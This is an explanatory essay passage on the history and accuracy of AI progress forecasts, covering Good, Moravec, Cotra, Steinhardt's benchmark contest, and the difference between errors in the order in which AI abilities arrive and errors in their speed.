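Some forecasters based their predicted order on evolution. In 1962 I. J. Good reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that only about a million of those years produced anything human. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a machine baby Newton would cost only slightly more than the baby. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten (10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars).

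In this order, building the lizard takes most of the ingenuity, and the rest mainly takes money. But Good's predicted dates kept changing. According to Muehlhauser, Good expected a useful artificial brain to be about 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

Moravec's 1998 essay on computer hardware replaced Good's guess with a calculation. He started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. It takes such a program about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second:

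1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second)

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. The estimate depends on the rest of the brain doing about as much useful computation for its size as the retina.

Computers have to double in speed between 16 and 17 times to get from 1,000 MIPS to 100 million. Starting in 1998, that takes 25 years (until 2023) if speed doubles every 18 months and 33 years (until 2031) if it doubles every two years. Moravec expected cheap machines of the required power in the 2020s. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times higher, which would add 11 to 15 years at the same rates.

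In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec set out a sequence of robots, each with computing power comparable to a particular animal's:

| Expected year | MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robots add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 | Lizard | General chores, using fixed programs |
| 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | 3 million | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
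| 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasoning |

Each robot has roughly 30 times the computing power of the one before and arrives ten years later, so the schedule assumes that computers double in speed about every two years. The order of the robots comes from the animals. Moravec had said that reasoning takes little computation, but he put robots that reason last because he wanted them to reason about a world they could already perceive and act in.

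The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec's essay predicted. By 2022 a graphics card for home computers could do nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the same as the computer instructions in his estimate. But the abilities came in a different order than he predicted, and programs proved new theorems before any robot could reliably do housework.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a more elaborate calculation of this kind, estimating when someone would be able to afford the computing power to *train* a system comparable to the brain. According to Alexander, she factored in the falling price of computing, economic growth, and growing investment in AI. Her median date for AI that could do everything as well as people was 2052.

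Two years later she moved it to 2040. She had corrected parts of the model, such as the price of computing, and lowered the standard for what counted. But by Alexander's count, about one and a half of her four reasons for the change amounted to being impressed by GPT models, even though the forecast was based on hardware.

### How the forecasts have fared

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. A forecaster can always predict human-level AI in about 20 years without having a view about which ability AI will master last.

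The sample was not very varied. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a later version of the same collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others, although he lists 29. The collectors were connected to the same futurist circles, so they may have missed forecasts from elsewhere.

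The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, not general intelligence. People could evidently be enthusiastic about a narrow ability without expecting the others to follow.

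Muehlhauser also found figures for Michie's 1972 poll, in which 27% of respondents expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. The first group was wrong, since no machine had reached that level by 1992. Whether the second group was wrong depends on what counts as adult level, though few people would have said the systems of 2022 had reached it.

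One famous forecast from the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke ...". Minsky denied saying it. The quotation gives the same date for five abilities with almost nothing in common, and readers evidently found that believable.

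*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains that old forecasts are hard to score because most are too vague, don't say how confident the forecaster was and can't be compared with a simple alternative method. Predictions of order avoid the last problem because they can be compared with a coin toss, which would correctly pick which of two abilities comes first half the time.

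### Predictions for the next year or two

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI scores on MMLU and MATH for June 2022. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine. MATH has problems from high school mathematics contests, on which computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the results in a 2023 post on their blog Planned Obsolescence.

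| Test | Earlier best | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 13 points | 24 points |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% | 6 points | 43 points |

The forecasters underestimated progress on both tests and got the order of the gains wrong. They expected AI to improve about twice as much on MMLU as on MATH, but it improved nearly twice as much on MATH as on MMLU. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, since guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Still, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any program would exceed 20% on MATH.

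Google's Minerva, the program that reached 50%, was a version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The forecasters may have treated mathematics as a separate ability that would need its own breakthrough. The paper that introduced MATH had encouraged this view by stating that larger models alone would not be enough.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. In 2022 he predicted the following year's scores, and the results fell near the middle of the range he expected. Having been surprised once seems to have helped him, at least on the same two tests.

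In 2017, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published a story about a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd sentences.

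Both answers were right about the two years. But a language model met the Winograd standard less than a year after the deadline, while robots had still not mastered housework in 2026. The panel had offered the two tasks as similar examples of what was out of reach. Yudkowsky used the silence to argue that experts who are confident about decades can't say much about the next two years. This is one anecdote, which he told to support his own argument, and the two answers he got were better than he suggests.

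### Errors of order and errors of speed

A wrong date doesn't necessarily come from a wrong order. Suppose that someone predicts ability A for 2030, B for 2040 and C for 2050. The actual dates could differ from the prediction in two ways:

| | A | B | C | Average error | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | | 2050 |
| Everything arrives early | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 | 5 years | 2045 |
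| The order is reversed | 2045 | 2035 | 2025 | 5 years | 2045 |

In both cases the abilities arrive on average five years earlier than predicted, and so does general ability. Someone who checked only the date of general ability would judge the two forecasts equally good, even though the order in the second was completely backwards.

Forecasters who underestimate investment mainly misjudge how fast AI will improve. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, both AI experts and experienced forecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. More spending makes every ability that improves with computing power arrive sooner, though not by the same amount.

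Cotra and Piper observe that language and programming progressed faster than the experts in the 2016 survey had expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly. Underestimating computing power can't explain both errors, because raising the estimate would correct the dates for language but make those for robots worse.

Forecasters also erred in both directions in a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy paid for. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 of its 111 questions and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

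Computing power may still be the reason AI did so well on the tests, even though measures of it were lower than people expected. Prieto notes that one of those measures covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Most of those run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics processors, so their speed is a poor guide to how much computing power AI companies were using.

Funding can also change the order in which AI masters abilities. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser cites, American agencies stopped funding machine translation after ALPAC's report, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared after Minsky and Papert published a book criticizing simple ones in 1969. Image recognition and translation later improved most through neural networks, so the loss of funding may have delayed both relative to chess, which didn't depend on neural networks. The delay may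 not have been long, since the networks of the 1970s would have lacked the data and computers they needed.
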